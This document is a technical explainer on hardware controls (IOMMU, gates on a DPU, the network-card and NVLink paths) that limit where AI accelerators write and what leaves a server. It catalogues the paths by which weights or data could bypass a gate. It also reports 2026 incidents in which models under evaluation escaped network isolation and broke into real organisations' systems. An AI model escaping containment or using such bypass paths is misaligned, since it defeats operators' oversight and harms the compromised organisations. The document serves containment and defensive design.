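# Controlling where AI accelerators can write their output and what reaches the network

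## How an accelerator's output reaches memory and the network

An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a tensor processing unit (TPU), is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, with its own memory. It works inside a server whose main processor (the CPU), memory and operating system form the host. In an ordinary server, the accelerator has no connection of its own to the outside network. It writes its results into memory, and other hardware reads them and sends them over the network.

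That arrangement lets an operator intervene in two places. Hardware settings can limit which memory the accelerator writes to, and a trusted component, the gate, can sit between that memory and the network so that all output must pass through it before leaving. Both controls depend on how data move inside a server, and the path of a single chatbot answer shows most of the relevant steps.

### From the accelerator to host memory

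A question to a chatbot arrives at the host as a web request. The CPU parses it, turns the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments a language model works with) and launches kernels, the programs that run on the accelerator. Chung, Jia and colleagues explain in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) that the CPU must also step in at least once for every token the model generates, for instance to choose the token or to detect that the answer has ended.

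A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay in accelerator memory. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB, and the accelerator reads all of them for each token. Its own memory delivers 2 to 3.35 terabytes a second, while PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its devices, carries 32 to 64 gigabytes a second to and from host memory. It is therefore more efficient to keep the weights in accelerator memory and send only small results over PCIe.

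A language model's results are very small. When the last kernel for a token finishes, accelerator memory holds either the number of the next token or the scores from which host software will pick one. Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) tested *Blink*, a design for serving language models, with recorded conversations whose answers averaged 463 tokens. At four bytes per token number, an average answer takes up less than two kilobytes.

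A copy engine usually carries the result across. This dedicated unit on the accelerator moves data under the CPU's direction and, as *HOCCL* (2026) notes, leaves the arithmetic units free for other work. It uses direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU copying the data.

Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, reconstructed how the host requests such a copy. They modified NVIDIA's open kernel driver to pause the software at the moment of submission, then read the commands from memory. The driver first writes a command into a buffer, giving a source address, a destination address and a length. It then adds an entry with the command's location to a queue and writes to a "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work. The GPU fetches the command and passes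 it to the copy engine. At the end of the sequence, the GPU writes a specified value to a specified address. Because the GPU's engines execute commands in order, host software can confirm that the copy is complete by checking for that value.

The part of the driver that rings the doorbell runs in the application's own process and reaches the GPU directly through a memory mapping. The operating system's kernel sets up that mapping once and is not involved in each copy afterwards, so a check on system calls would miss the copies. Besides the answer, the accelerator writes completion values and, where the driver requests them, timestamps. On the machine that Yan and colleagues tested, it also read its commands from host memory. If an operator allowed the accelerator to access only a single output buffer, it would probably stop working.

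Other units besides the copy engine can also move data. For copies to the GPU of less than 24 KiB, Yan and colleagues observed that the driver put the data inside the command and had the compute engine write it. Kernels can also access host memory without a copy command. *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) describes how GPU threads can directly access a region of host memory that the host has mapped for the GPU and pinned, meaning that the operating system will not move it. Restricting the copy engine alone would therefore not stop kernels from accessing host memory.

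All of these accesses to host memory cross PCIe, where a single piece of hardware, the IOMMU, can check them. It translates the addresses that devices use for DMA and blocks access to those outside a device's permitted ranges. In the remapping mode that AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* describes, each device has its own address space, and an attempt to reach an unmapped page causes a fault. However, AMD recommends passthrough mode for its Instinct data-centre accelerators. This mode turns remapping off and gives the whole machine one shared address space, so the IOMMU does not confine the accelerator's writes.

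### From host memory to the cable

The token number is now in host memory. Serving software turns it back into text, adds it to the web response and, on most public services, encrypts the response. The operating system then adds the headers needed to route it across the internet. A gate further along the path can count and time the packets, but it cannot read an encrypted answer unless it holds the keys or does the encrypting itself.

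Output bound for the network next goes through the network card. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) explains that a traditional card takes a packet the host has prepared, puts it in a frame for the local link and transmits it. To hand over the packet, the driver leaves it in a buffer, posts a descriptor (a short record of the buffer's address and length) and signals the card. The card then reads the buffer by DMA and sends the contents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange for the virtual network devices that cloud machines use, and physical cards follow much the same pattern. The descriptor does not indicate whether the buffer holds a chatbot's answer or some other data. Whoever can write descriptors and get the card to act on them can send out any memory the card is able to read.

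A SmartNIC is a network card with programmable logic in the path that packets take. A data processing unit (DPU) also has general-purpose processor cores, memory and its own Linux system. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's BlueField-3 as its example, which joins a network card to 8 to 16 Arm cores. Usage varies, and Kfoury and colleagues count DPUs as SmartNICs. The separate operating system makes a DPU attractive for a gate, because a check that runs on the DPU can keep working after an intruder has taken over the host, provided that the host cannot reconfigure the DPU.

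### Routes that leave the host out

The ordinary path, through host memory, is slow for small pieces of data, so engineers have good reason to look for shortcuts. Yan and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 500 nanoseconds for the copy engine itself. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on loading stored model state into GPUs, reports that submitting one copy through NVIDIA's software takes 5 to 7 microseconds, roughly ten times as long.

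Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA across a network, so that a card can read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. In the one-sided form that Wahlgren and colleagues describe, the machine that starts the transfer specifies the exact addresses on the other machine. If the hardware allows peer-to-peer transfer, which is DMA directly between devices, those addresses can be in accelerator memory.

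*Blink* serves users without involving the host's CPU once the system is running. A DPU receives the question, places it in GPU memory by RDMA, fetches the tokens from there and streams the answer to the user, while a kernel that never exits does the scheduling on the GPU. Siavashi and colleagues report that this cut the 99th-percentile time to first token by a factor of up to 8.47 compared with three widely used serving systems. *DualPath* instead uses the network card in place of the copy engine to move data between host memory and the GPU in the same machine.

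A checking program on the DPU could inspect every answer that *Blink* sends, while one on the host could inspect none, so the design looks promising for a gate. However, both systems also give the network-facing device direct access to accelerator memory, which holds the weights in most deployments.

### Where the accelerator may write, and what the network may send

These routes show why an operator has to consider where the accelerator may write separately from which bytes network hardware may send. Where the accelerator may write depends on the IOMMU, the accelerator's own address tables and who can change either of them. The bytes that network hardware may send depend on what the network card can read and who writes its descriptors.

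Suppose an operator confines the accelerator to one buffer but lets the network card read all memory, including the accelerator's. An intruder on the host can point a descriptor at the weights and have the card send them out, even though the accelerator has written only where it was allowed to. If the card may read only one outgoing buffer but the accelerator can also write to that buffer, unchecked output goes out alongside checked output.

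Controlling both where an accelerator writes and what reaches the network requires two areas of memory. The accelerator writes its output to a staging buffer that network hardware cannot read. The gate examines the output and releases it by placing a checked copy in a second area, which the network card can read but the accelerator cannot alter. This control depends on whether those permissions are enforced and who can change them.

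### Three aims, three adversaries

Operators want such a gate for three purposes, and under each of them the designer has to distrust someone else.

One purpose of these controls is to prevent the theft of model weights. The adversary is anyone who might gain control of the host, either an intruder with stolen credentials or an employee with administrator rights. The model's answers are harmless in themselves, since the service exists to send them out. Theft would involve far more data than normal use, because 140 GB of weights is about seventy million times as large as a two-kilobyte answer. But the cards in one of the test machines that Wahlgren and colleagues used run at 100 gigabits a second, fast enough to send out the weights in about eleven seconds. A gate for this purpose does not need to examine the content of answers closely, but it cannot be a program that the host's administrator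 can stop.

Another purpose is to keep private data, such as a hospital's records or a customer's prompts, from leaking. The data's owner distrusts the code that processes the data and often the company that runs the machine. Limiting the size of the output helps little here, because a diagnosis or a password fits easily into one answer. Abdollahi and colleagues describe an earlier system, MICA, that handles this case with confidential VMs, virtual machines whose memory the processor hardware protects from the host's own software. Each virtual machine declares in advance which channels it may use to reach the others or the host. Trusted firmware enforces the declaration, prevents later changes to it, and includes it in an attestation, a signed report of what is running, which the data's owner can read before handing anything over. A gate that only the machine's operator controls would give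 the data's owner no assurance, even if it protected the operator's weights well.

The remaining purpose is containment, which means confining a workload that misbehaves, whether it is ordinary code or an AI agent. *Airlock* considers an extreme case, in which the agent has taken over its entire virtual machine (VM), including the kernel, and the host may be helping it. A supervisor runs in a second confidential VM, where the agent cannot switch it off, and handles all of the agent's network and file operations. The design still requires trust in the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's own code. It does not cover misuse of remote services that the policy permits, and the paper does not claim to close every timing channel. On the development board used for testing, throughput over the supervised connection was 51 to 70 per cent lower than with a supervisor in the agent's own VM. *Airlock*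 controls an agent's files and connections, not an accelerator's writes, but its argument for putting enforcement where the workload cannot reach it applies to both.

Events in 2026 made that case more pressing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models under evaluation bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later put the count at four. OpenAI's technical report says the company now plans for the possibility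 that any single workload, service or machine has been compromised, and is adding independent layers of control, some of which prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary.

A gate on the accelerator might not have stopped any of this. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable, and a misconfigured hardware gate is as open as any other misconfigured gate. A language model also produces only text. In OpenAI's evaluations, separate virtual computers with their own network arrangements carried out the actions that the text called for. The commands would have passed through a gate beside the accelerator as ordinary output, on their way to a machine the gate did not control.

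## Listing every path out of the accelerator

A gate controls only the traffic that passes through it, so a designer needs a list of every way data can leave accelerator memory before choosing any settings. For each path, the list should name the device that starts the transfer and the hardware that could block it. The list needs to identify the starting device because a limit on one device does not restrict another.

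The table below covers a typical server. NVLink directly connects NVIDIA accelerators to each other, and xGMI does the same for AMD accelerators. The root complex is the part of the main processor where PCIe traffic arrives and the IOMMU can check it.

| Path | What starts the transfer | Hardware that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator writes to host memory | The accelerator | The IOMMU |
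| CPU reads accelerator memory | The CPU | The CPU's page tables, which the host's kernel controls, and the accelerator's own memory protection |
| Network card reads accelerator memory | The card, at the request of the host, the accelerator or a remote machine | The IOMMU, if the traffic goes through the root complex |
| Drive reads accelerator memory | The drive, at the request of the host | The IOMMU, if the traffic goes through the root complex |
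| Data crosses NVLink or xGMI | Either accelerator | The accelerators' own address tables and any switch on the link |
| Data leaves by a management port | The server's management controller | The accelerator's firmware |

An operator who confined the accelerator's writes to a single buffer in host memory would have dealt with only the first row.

According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025), a GPU's copy engine can move data only to and from host memory, because other devices do not generally expose their memory to it. GPUs do expose their memory, through a range of PCIe addresses called a BAR (after the base address register that sets its location). Any device that can send requests to these addresses can read whatever the GPU's driver has mapped there.

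The CPU can use the window too. NVIDIA's *GPUNetIO Installation and Setup* describes GDRCopy, a kernel module that lets the CPU access GPU memory directly, without calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. The IOMMU handles requests from devices, so the CPU's reads don't pass through it.

### How a network card reads accelerator memory

GPUDirect RDMA is NVIDIA's name for peer-to-peer transfers between a GPU and a network card or other device. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) sets out the sequence, which for an outgoing transfer runs as follows:

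1. A program asks its communication library to send some data, giving an address and a length.
2. The library asks CUDA whether the address belongs to host memory or GPU memory.
3. If it belongs to GPU memory, the network card's driver asks NVIDIA's driver to pin the pages and map them into the GPU's window.
4. The card's driver loads the resulting addresses into the card's DMA engine.
5. The card reads those addresses just as it would read host memory, and sends the contents.

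At no step does the accelerator write the data anywhere. Rules about where it may write therefore leave this path fully open.

The mapping usually outlasts the transfer. Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA recommends leaving it pinned in case the program sends from the same region again. Mappings also come in units of 64 KB, so mapping a 2 KB answer exposes about 62 KB of adjacent memory. The size of the window may not limit what can be exposed. In NVIDIA's example, an A100 with 80 GB of memory has a 128 GB window, enough to cover all of the card's memory.

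NVIDIA's driver normally lets only the process that owns a block of GPU memory map it for another device. An older method, deprecated but still supported, requires only that software present two numeric tokens. Both checks run in the host's kernel, so they offer no protection against an intruder who controls it.

Direct access to GPU memory by network cards is easy to overlook in the inventory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a kernel module, nvidia-peermem, that lets network cards read and write GPU memory. An administrator has to load the module by hand, so finding it loaded is a useful sign that this path is open, but the path may be open without it. Recent Linux kernels offer another mechanism, DMA-BUF, and NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* notes that NCCL, the company's library for communication between GPUs, detects and enables it automatically.

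The inventory also has to list PCIe functions rather than cards. A function is a separately addressed part of a PCIe device, and one card can have several. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Patch Support for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9* describes an additional function on these network cards, a "side DMA engine" that reads and writes GPU memory directly. In the sample listing in NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing*, each card's ordinary function and side engine have quite different PCIe addresses. If an operator restricted only the ordinary function, the side engine could still be able to read GPU memory.

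The IOMMU can check a card's reads only if they reach it. When a GPU and a network card share a PCIe switch, the switch can pass traffic straight between them unless access control services (ACS), a PCIe feature, send it up to the root complex. NVIDIA tells operators of machines without virtualisation to turn ACS off, and AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives the same advice. A server that follows this advice for speed has no IOMMU check on that path.

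Liang Yan's slides, *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, report that transfers between an H100 GPU and a ConnectX-7 network card on the same switch ran at about 390 gigabits a second when they went directly and about 85 when ACS was on. A second set of results in the slides gives 120 for the direct route, so the gain seems to depend heavily on the machine. In a virtual machine, address translation services (ATS), which let a device obtain translated addresses in advance, brought the speed back from 85 to 390. With ATS, protection depends partly on the card using only the addresses that the IOMMU gave it.

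### When the accelerator makes its own network requests

With GPUDirect RDMA, the host still requests each transfer, so trusted host software could at least record it. GPU-initiated networking removes that opportunity because code running on the GPU can start network transfers without the CPU. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) describes how NCCL 2.28 supports this.

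The design is mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, usually spread over different GPUs. This takes many small transfers whose destinations are known only once the model is running, and returning to the CPU for each one adds delay. An earlier technique from 2016 let a GPU trigger network operations, but the CPU had to write the descriptors beforehand.

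The new design has three layers. Software on the host opens the connections and registers the regions of memory that transfers may use. Code on the GPU then calls functions that write to remote memory or notify a remote GPU. The bottom layer is one of two backends, which carry the request to the network card in different ways.

With the direct backend, GPU threads write an entry in GPU memory that gives the source, destination and other details of the transfer, then write to the card's doorbell register. The card reads the entry, carries out the transfer and records its completion where the GPU can read it. Only the initial registration passes through host software, so a monitor there would have no record of what the GPU sent or when.

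The proxy backend puts the CPU back in the request path. The GPU writes a 64-byte descriptor to a queue in host memory, and a CPU thread reads it and passes the operation to the network card. The card can still fetch the data directly from GPU memory, so the data need not pass through the CPU. A trusted version of this thread could refuse requests, but NCCL's own thread only translates them and is part of the application whose output the gate is supposed to check.

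Hamidouche and colleagues measured the delay by sending messages of 4 to 128 bytes back and forth between two H100 GPUs. A round trip took 16.7 microseconds with the direct backend and 18.0 with the proxy. NVSHMEM, an older NVIDIA library, took 24.3 microseconds when the GPU drove the card and 16.0 with its other transport, which uses a CPU thread. Involving the CPU therefore adds little delay for small messages. But the test had only one pair of GPUs, and a CPU thread serving thousands of transfers at once might add more.

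They also tried the design in DeepEP, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models. On two servers with eight GPUs each, the new version moved data between the servers at 84.36 gigabytes a second, against 84.97 for the NVSHMEM version. On eight servers, both ran at 53 to 54. In a mode for generating answers, where delay matters more, the new version was 9 per cent faster on two servers. The main benefit is that programmers get these transfers in a library they already use, so the path is likely to appear on ordinary AI servers.

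An operator should not rely on NCCL's settings to close the direct path. NCCL uses the direct backend if the hardware supports it and the proxy otherwise, but an application can override that choice with an environment variable, so a workload that can change the variable can undo the restriction.

Data can also leave inside the request itself. One of the functions sends a small value directly, and the proxy's descriptors have room for one. A GPU that can write to the card's queue can therefore send out a password a few bytes at a time, even if the card has no permission to read any GPU buffer.

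A remote machine can also start a transfer. *NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026) lists a function that reads from a remote GPU's memory as well as one that writes to it. With the read function, a machine elsewhere on the network can fetch data from a region that the local host has registered, without any code on the local GPU requesting the transfer. The paper's comparison of similar libraries includes one for AMD GPUs, so operators of other hardware also need to look for this path.

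### Drives, links and management ports

GPUDirect Storage applies the same approach to files. The CPU prepares the request, and a DMA engine in or near the storage device moves the data through the GPU's window. According to NVIDIA's guide, this engine may be in a drive, a storage controller or, if the files are on another machine, a network card. Traffic that an operator thinks of as storage can therefore go straight onto the network. A local drive is also a path out, because another program can later read what the GPU saved there and send it over the network.

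Links between accelerators bypass PCIe. Goldman and colleagues describe how code on one GPU can obtain a pointer to another GPU's memory and then access it with ordinary load and store instructions, at up to 900 gigabytes per second on an H100, counting both directions. These accesses do not pass through the IOMMU. AMD states that its Instinct accelerators transfer data to each other over xGMI instead of PCIe, while network cards still reach them over PCIe.

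Separate IOMMU settings do little to isolate two GPUs if one can write directly into the other's memory. An IOMMU group is the smallest set of devices that the Linux kernel can isolate from the rest. Kardashevskiy (2018), in *powerpc/powernv/npu*, proposed grouping GPUs on IBM POWER9 servers that had direct connections bypassing PCI. In a follow-up, Kardashevskiy (2019) explains that the platform put V100 GPUs joined by NVLink in the same group, although users wanted to assign them to virtual machines one at a time.

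Other hardware can restrict these links. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how software controlling the NVLink switches uses partitions to separate groups of GPUs. A firewall in the GPU itself can also refuse access over NVLink when the GPU's confidential mode is on. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, an NVLink domain can include several servers, and the default partition lets all the GPUs in the domain communicate. With that default, the inventory has to include every server in the domain, because a GPU can pass data to another GPU whose network card has no gate.

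Turning NVLink off might not stop the exchange either, because Goldman and colleagues' library falls back to PCIe. The IOMMU could check that traffic, but NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems* warns that direct copies between GPUs do not work on non-virtualised Linux machines with the IOMMU enabled, and recommends passthrough mode.

Management ports carry far less data. NVIDIA's documentation for Fabric Manager, the software that runs NVLink switches, lists the SMBus Post-Box Interface, a slow connection for managing a GPU. This usually connects the GPU to a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main board. The controller has its own network port and can monitor the hardware even when the host is off. Its traffic bypasses any IOMMU and any gate on the main network path.

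SMBus runs at no more than 1 MHz, or roughly one megabit a second. At that rate 140 GB of weights would take about thirteen days to leave, even if the interface gave access to them, but a password would take less than a millisecond. An operator protecting weights might accept this path and only monitor it, while one protecting medical records should put the management network behind its own control.

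### The condition for a sound gate

Once the inventory is complete, the designer can draw it as a graph, with a node for each memory region and each device. An arrow runs from a region to each device that may read it, and from a device to each region it may write to. A direct link between two devices, including one device's access to another's registers, also gets an arrow.

Every path from accelerator memory to the wire must pass through the gate. To test this, the designer deletes the gate and all its arrows from the graph, then searches for any remaining route from memory to the wire. If one exists, data can bypass the gate. An ordinary graph search takes only a moment, even for a large cluster, so the designer can repeat it after each change.

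The staging buffer has to be separate from outgoing memory because the network card must not be able to read any region that the accelerator can write to. This rule applies even to hardware that lacks GPUDirect RDMA. For DGX Spark, a small computer that does not support it, NVIDIA instructs programmers to put network queues and packets in host memory that the GPU can also use. The GPU's output then reaches the card without a check, even though the card never accesses GPU memory.

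Checking pairs of permissions is not enough, because data can reach the card in several steps. A drive might read a region that the accelerator writes to and copy the contents to a second region that the card can read. Each region follows the rule on its own, but together they let data bypass the gate.

The graph is based on the assumption that a device can copy anything it reads to anywhere it can write. A drive does not normally forward files on its own, but the assumption is reasonable because an intruder on the host can command the drive to do so.

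If all host memory were one node, no gate could meet the condition, because the accelerator has to write to some of that memory and the card has to read from some of it. The designer should divide memory by page, because the hardware enforces boundaries only between whole pages. Two buffers that share a page therefore have to count as one node.

The graph should omit an arrow only if hardware blocks the access and the adversary cannot change the setting. It should include access through mappings left over from earlier transfers and account for settings that change at startup. NVIDIA notes that the ACS settings it recommends for virtualisation hosts are lost at each reboot, so a graph drawn before a reboot may no longer be accurate.

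### Closing the paths in a small server

Consider a server with two GPUs, one network card and one drive, all on the same PCIe switch. NVLink also joins the GPUs. Following the usual performance advice, the operator has turned ACS off and put the IOMMU in passthrough mode. Assume for now that the operator trusts the host's software and runs the gate as a program on the host.

The four regions of host memory that matter are the staging buffer, a command area for the GPUs' commands and completion values, an outgoing area for released output and the card's queues, and an incoming buffer for files and packets. Each table cell gives the permission before and after the changes, with R for read and W for write.

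| Device | GPU memory | Staging buffer | Command area | Outgoing area | Incoming buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each GPU | RW → RW | RW → W | RW → RW | RW → none | RW → R |
| Network card | RW → none | RW → none | RW → none | RW → RW | RW → W |
| Drive | RW → none | RW → none | RW → none | RW → none | RW → W |
| Gate | none → none | R → R | none → none | W → W | none → none |

The drive also needs its own command queues, which the table leaves out because no GPU can write to them after the changes. If the service has to save output, the gate should check that output too and copy it to memory that no GPU can alter.

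Before the changes, the shortest open path runs from GPU memory directly to the network card. The operator closes it by denying the card access to both GPUs' windows and turning on ACS so that the IOMMU can enforce the denial. Data for the network must then go through host memory, which can be slower. On some servers with A100 GPUs, according to NVIDIA, the direct path between network card and GPU sustains 50 gigabytes a second, while the processor's PCIe connection sustains only 25. The lower speed hardly matters for a chatbot, since 25 gigabytes is enough for about twelve million two-kilobyte answers every second. It would slow a model spread over several servers much more, because its GPUs exchange data over the network while they compute.

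If the operator kept the direct path and used ACS only to have the IOMMU check it, data the card read from permitted GPU memory would still leave without passing through the gate, because the IOMMU would check only the addresses. In Liang Yan's tests, this setup also reduced the speed from about 390 gigabits a second to 85.

A second path, used by GPU-initiated networking, runs from the GPUs to the card's queues and doorbell. The operator has to block the GPUs' access to the queues and registers so that only the gate can give the card work. Based on Hamidouche and colleagues' figures, going through the CPU appears to add about 1.3 microseconds to a round trip, not counting the time the gate takes to examine the output.

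When the IOMMU is in passthrough mode, the GPUs can also write straight into the outgoing area. Closing this path requires switching the IOMMU to remapping mode and giving each GPU access only to the regions in the table. The buffers stay in the same place, so the IOMMU's mappings rarely have to change, which should keep the overhead low.

Data can also leave the GPU indirectly if the drive reads GPU memory and then writes to the outgoing area. To prevent this, the operator turns off GPUDirect Storage and limits the drive to the incoming buffer. With a single drive, this should barely reduce bandwidth. NVIDIA's engineers measured 13.3 gigabytes a second from four drives together, or about 3.3 each, far below what the route through host memory can carry. Loading files then requires an extra copy, and the buffer takes up some host memory.

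The operator can leave NVLink on once the card cannot read either GPU. If the operator blocked the card from only the first GPU, that GPU could copy data to the second, where the card could read it. Disabling NVLink would also reduce performance more than closing any other path. In one of Hamidouche and colleagues' tests on a server with eight GPUs, doing so cut the transfer rate from 185 to 47 gigabytes a second.

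After these changes, deleting the gate from the graph leaves no route from GPU memory to the network, as long as the host is trustworthy. If the aim is to stop an intruder on the host from stealing weights, the graph must also include the CPU. The CPU can read GPU memory, write to the outgoing area and change the IOMMU's tables, so the intruder has a path around the gate that no IOMMU setting can close.

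The gate then has to run outside the host's control, for example on a DPU, and this also limits the choice of software. NVIDIA requires operators who want to use GPU-initiated networking with a BlueField DPU to switch it to "NIC mode", which gives the host control of the DPU's internal network card. A DPU in that mode cannot also serve as a gate outside the host's control.

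## Confining the accelerator's writes with an IOMMU

In the two-GPU server, the operator relied on the IOMMU to limit each GPU's host-memory writes to the staging buffer and the command area. The IOMMU applies that limit to every request that reaches it, whether from a copy engine or a kernel. How well the limit holds depends mainly on who fills in the IOMMU's tables and on a few performance settings that let traffic bypass the check.

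### One write, step by step

Suppose the staging buffer is 64 MiB long and starts at device address 1 GiB. Device addresses exist only for the IOMMU to translate, so the physical memory behind the buffer can be anywhere in the machine. The accelerator now writes a result to a point 20,496 bytes into the buffer. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Implementation of IOMMU-Based DMA Isolation*, describe how the hardware handles such a request on RISC-V, an open processor design:

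1. The request arrives with the device address, the data and an identifier for the sender. On PCIe this is the requester ID, made up of the sender's bus, device and function numbers.
2. The IOMMU looks up the ID in a table of devices. The device's entry leads to its domain, which is an address space with its own page tables.
3. The IOMMU searches the IOTLB, a cache of recent translations and their permissions. If the page is there, the IOMMU skips the next step.
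4. Otherwise it walks the page tables. An entry in the top table covers 1 GiB, one in the middle table 2 MiB and one in the bottom table 4 KiB. Counting from zero, this write leads to entry 1 of the top table, entry 0 of the middle one and entry 5 of the bottom one. The remaining 16 bytes give the position within the page.
5. The IOMMU checks that the page's entry permits writing.
6. If it does, the IOMMU substitutes the physical address and forwards the write to memory. If it does not, or if the walk found no entry, the IOMMU blocks the write, adds a record to a fault queue and interrupts the CPU.

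Intel, AMD and Arm use other table formats, often with a fourth level, but the lookup sequence is much the same. A write to the first byte past the end of the buffer would lead to entry 32 of the middle table. If software has left that entry empty, the walk stops there and the write never reaches memory.

The fault record identifies the device and the access it attempted. A sample Intel log message in the Linux kernel documentation's *x86 IOMMU Support* gives the device's PCIe address, the memory address and the reason for the fault, which is that the page's entry does not allow writing. The accelerator receives no error, because PCIe writes do not get a reply. When Liu and colleagues deliberately blocked an accelerator's accesses, the user saw only timeouts and aborted runs. They found almost no faults when the configuration was correct, so a gate can reasonably treat every fault as an alarm.

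All of this relies on the requester ID being genuine. Access control services (ACS), which the operator turned on in the two-GPU server, include a setting called source validation. When it is on, a switch port rejects requests whose bus number does not belong to anything below that port, so a device cannot use the permissions of a device on another branch.

### Setting up the tables

Software has to prepare the tables before the accelerator starts using the bus. It first creates a domain for that accelerator alone, because devices in the same domain share all its permissions. It then adds entries that let the accelerator write to the staging buffer, and entries for the other regions the accelerator needs, such as the command area and the incoming buffer.

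Some page table formats, including RISC-V's, have no write-only permission, so an accelerator that can write to the staging buffer could also read earlier results from it. If the accelerator runs jobs from different customers in turn, the gate should erase each result from the buffer after releasing it.

Everything else can stay out of the tables, since an address without an entry causes a fault. Intel machines have two exceptions. Firmware can list reserved regions that particular devices must still reach, and the operating system is expected to map them. One region in the kernel documentation's sample boot log is 10 MiB long. An operator should check whether the accelerator is on this list. The IOMMU also leaves a 1 MiB range of addresses untranslated because the hardware treats writes there as interrupts, which need a separate control called interrupt remapping.

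The domain has to be attached before the accelerator can send its first request. *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* cites earlier work by Morgan and colleagues in which a malicious device changed the IOMMU's page tables during startup, before the operating system had turned the IOMMU on. A setting on PCIe devices controls whether they may start transfers, and it should stay off until the domain is attached.

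The IOMMU's tables also need protection. They sit in ordinary memory, as do the queues through which software commands the IOMMU, so no device's domain may include either. A device can also do harm through memory it legitimately shares with its driver. *sIOPMP* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack by Markettos and colleagues that got around the IOMMU through a shared ring of descriptors. The accelerator's command area is shared in the same way, so the driver should check that any address or length it reads from there falls within the permitted regions before using it.

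An IOMMU doesn't restrain an intruder who controls the host's kernel, because the kernel writes the IOMMU's tables. Some processors add a check that the kernel cannot override. According to Feng and colleagues, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, which both support confidential VMs, record who owns each page of memory and check devices' memory accesses against that record. This keeps an accelerator out of a confidential VM's memory even if the host maps it there. But the host can still give the accelerator access to ordinary memory, so the accelerator can write to the outgoing area if that area is in ordinary memory.

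### How Windows isolates GPUs

Windows has used IOMMUs to confine GPUs since 2018. Microsoft's *IOMMU-based GPU isolation* explains that the graphics part of the kernel creates one domain for each logical adapter, which is either a single GPU or several linked ones. Linked GPUs share a domain, so the IOMMU applies the same memory mappings to all of them.

A working GPU needs access to more memory than an output buffer. The memory that Windows maps for it includes memory that the driver allocates for its own use, memory that holds graphics data while the GPU works on it, the "fences" that signal completed work, and regions that firmware has reserved. Windows checks that the reserved regions don't overlap memory that the operating system manages, because otherwise a driver could get access to any memory by describing it as reserved.

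Data can also leave the accelerator when the machine changes power state, because the driver may save part of the GPU's memory to host memory. Windows maps a region for this and unmaps it afterwards. In a server with a gate, that region would need the same treatment as the staging buffer, because network hardware must not be able to read it.

Drivers have to get their memory through functions that also update the IOMMU's tables. Microsoft tests this by scanning the driver for calls to the older functions, which allocate memory without notifying the graphics kernel. A driver can still mistakenly free memory before unmapping it, in which case Windows may give those pages to another program while the GPU can still reach them.

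Switching a GPU from one domain to another takes several steps, and a request that arrives partway through may get the wrong translation. Windows therefore stops scheduling work, waits for the GPU to finish, and requires the driver to prevent it from using the bus until the switch is complete. A gate that reassigns accelerators between customers would need a similar pause.

The original version attached the domain either shortly after the GPU started or when someone first created a secure virtual machine, so the GPU ran unprotected until then. It was on by default only on PCs that used Application Guard, a feature that ran the Edge browser in a virtual machine. The newer version, described in Microsoft's *IOMMU DMA remapping*, arrived with Windows 11 22H2. It attaches the domain before the GPU can access any memory, and Microsoft requires discrete graphics cards to support it to be certified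 for that generation of drivers.

The newer version was introduced for compatibility as well as security. Many GPUs can address only 1 TB of memory, and Windows will not start a GPU that cannot reach all the memory in the machine. With remapping, Windows can map device addresses below the GPU's limit to physical memory above it. A machine may therefore have remapping on for compatibility, so an operator who finds it on still needs to check which pages the GPU can reach.

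### Page sizes and the bytes around a result

Mapping a 64 MiB buffer in 4 KiB pages takes 16,384 entries in the IOMMU's tables, which occupy 128 KiB at the usual 8 bytes per entry. If the buffer's memory is in aligned blocks of 2 MiB, entries in the middle table can point to the blocks directly, and 32 entries are enough.

Larger pages also make the IOTLB more effective. A four-entry IOTLB, the size in Liu and colleagues' test system, covers 16 KiB of the buffer with 4 KiB pages and would cover 8 MiB with 2 MiB pages. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* examines this choice for network drivers, which have to balance fewer IOTLB misses against the unused memory that large pages tie up. The choice is simpler for a staging buffer, which keeps its size and position while the service runs, so 2 MiB pages are usually better.

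The IOMMU cannot grant access to less than one page. If software maps a 100-byte result buffer on a 4 KiB page, the accelerator can also write to the other 3,996 bytes. On a 2 MiB page, it could write to the other 2,097,052 bytes. If any of those bytes hold the network card's descriptors, the accelerator could change what the card sends without causing a fault.

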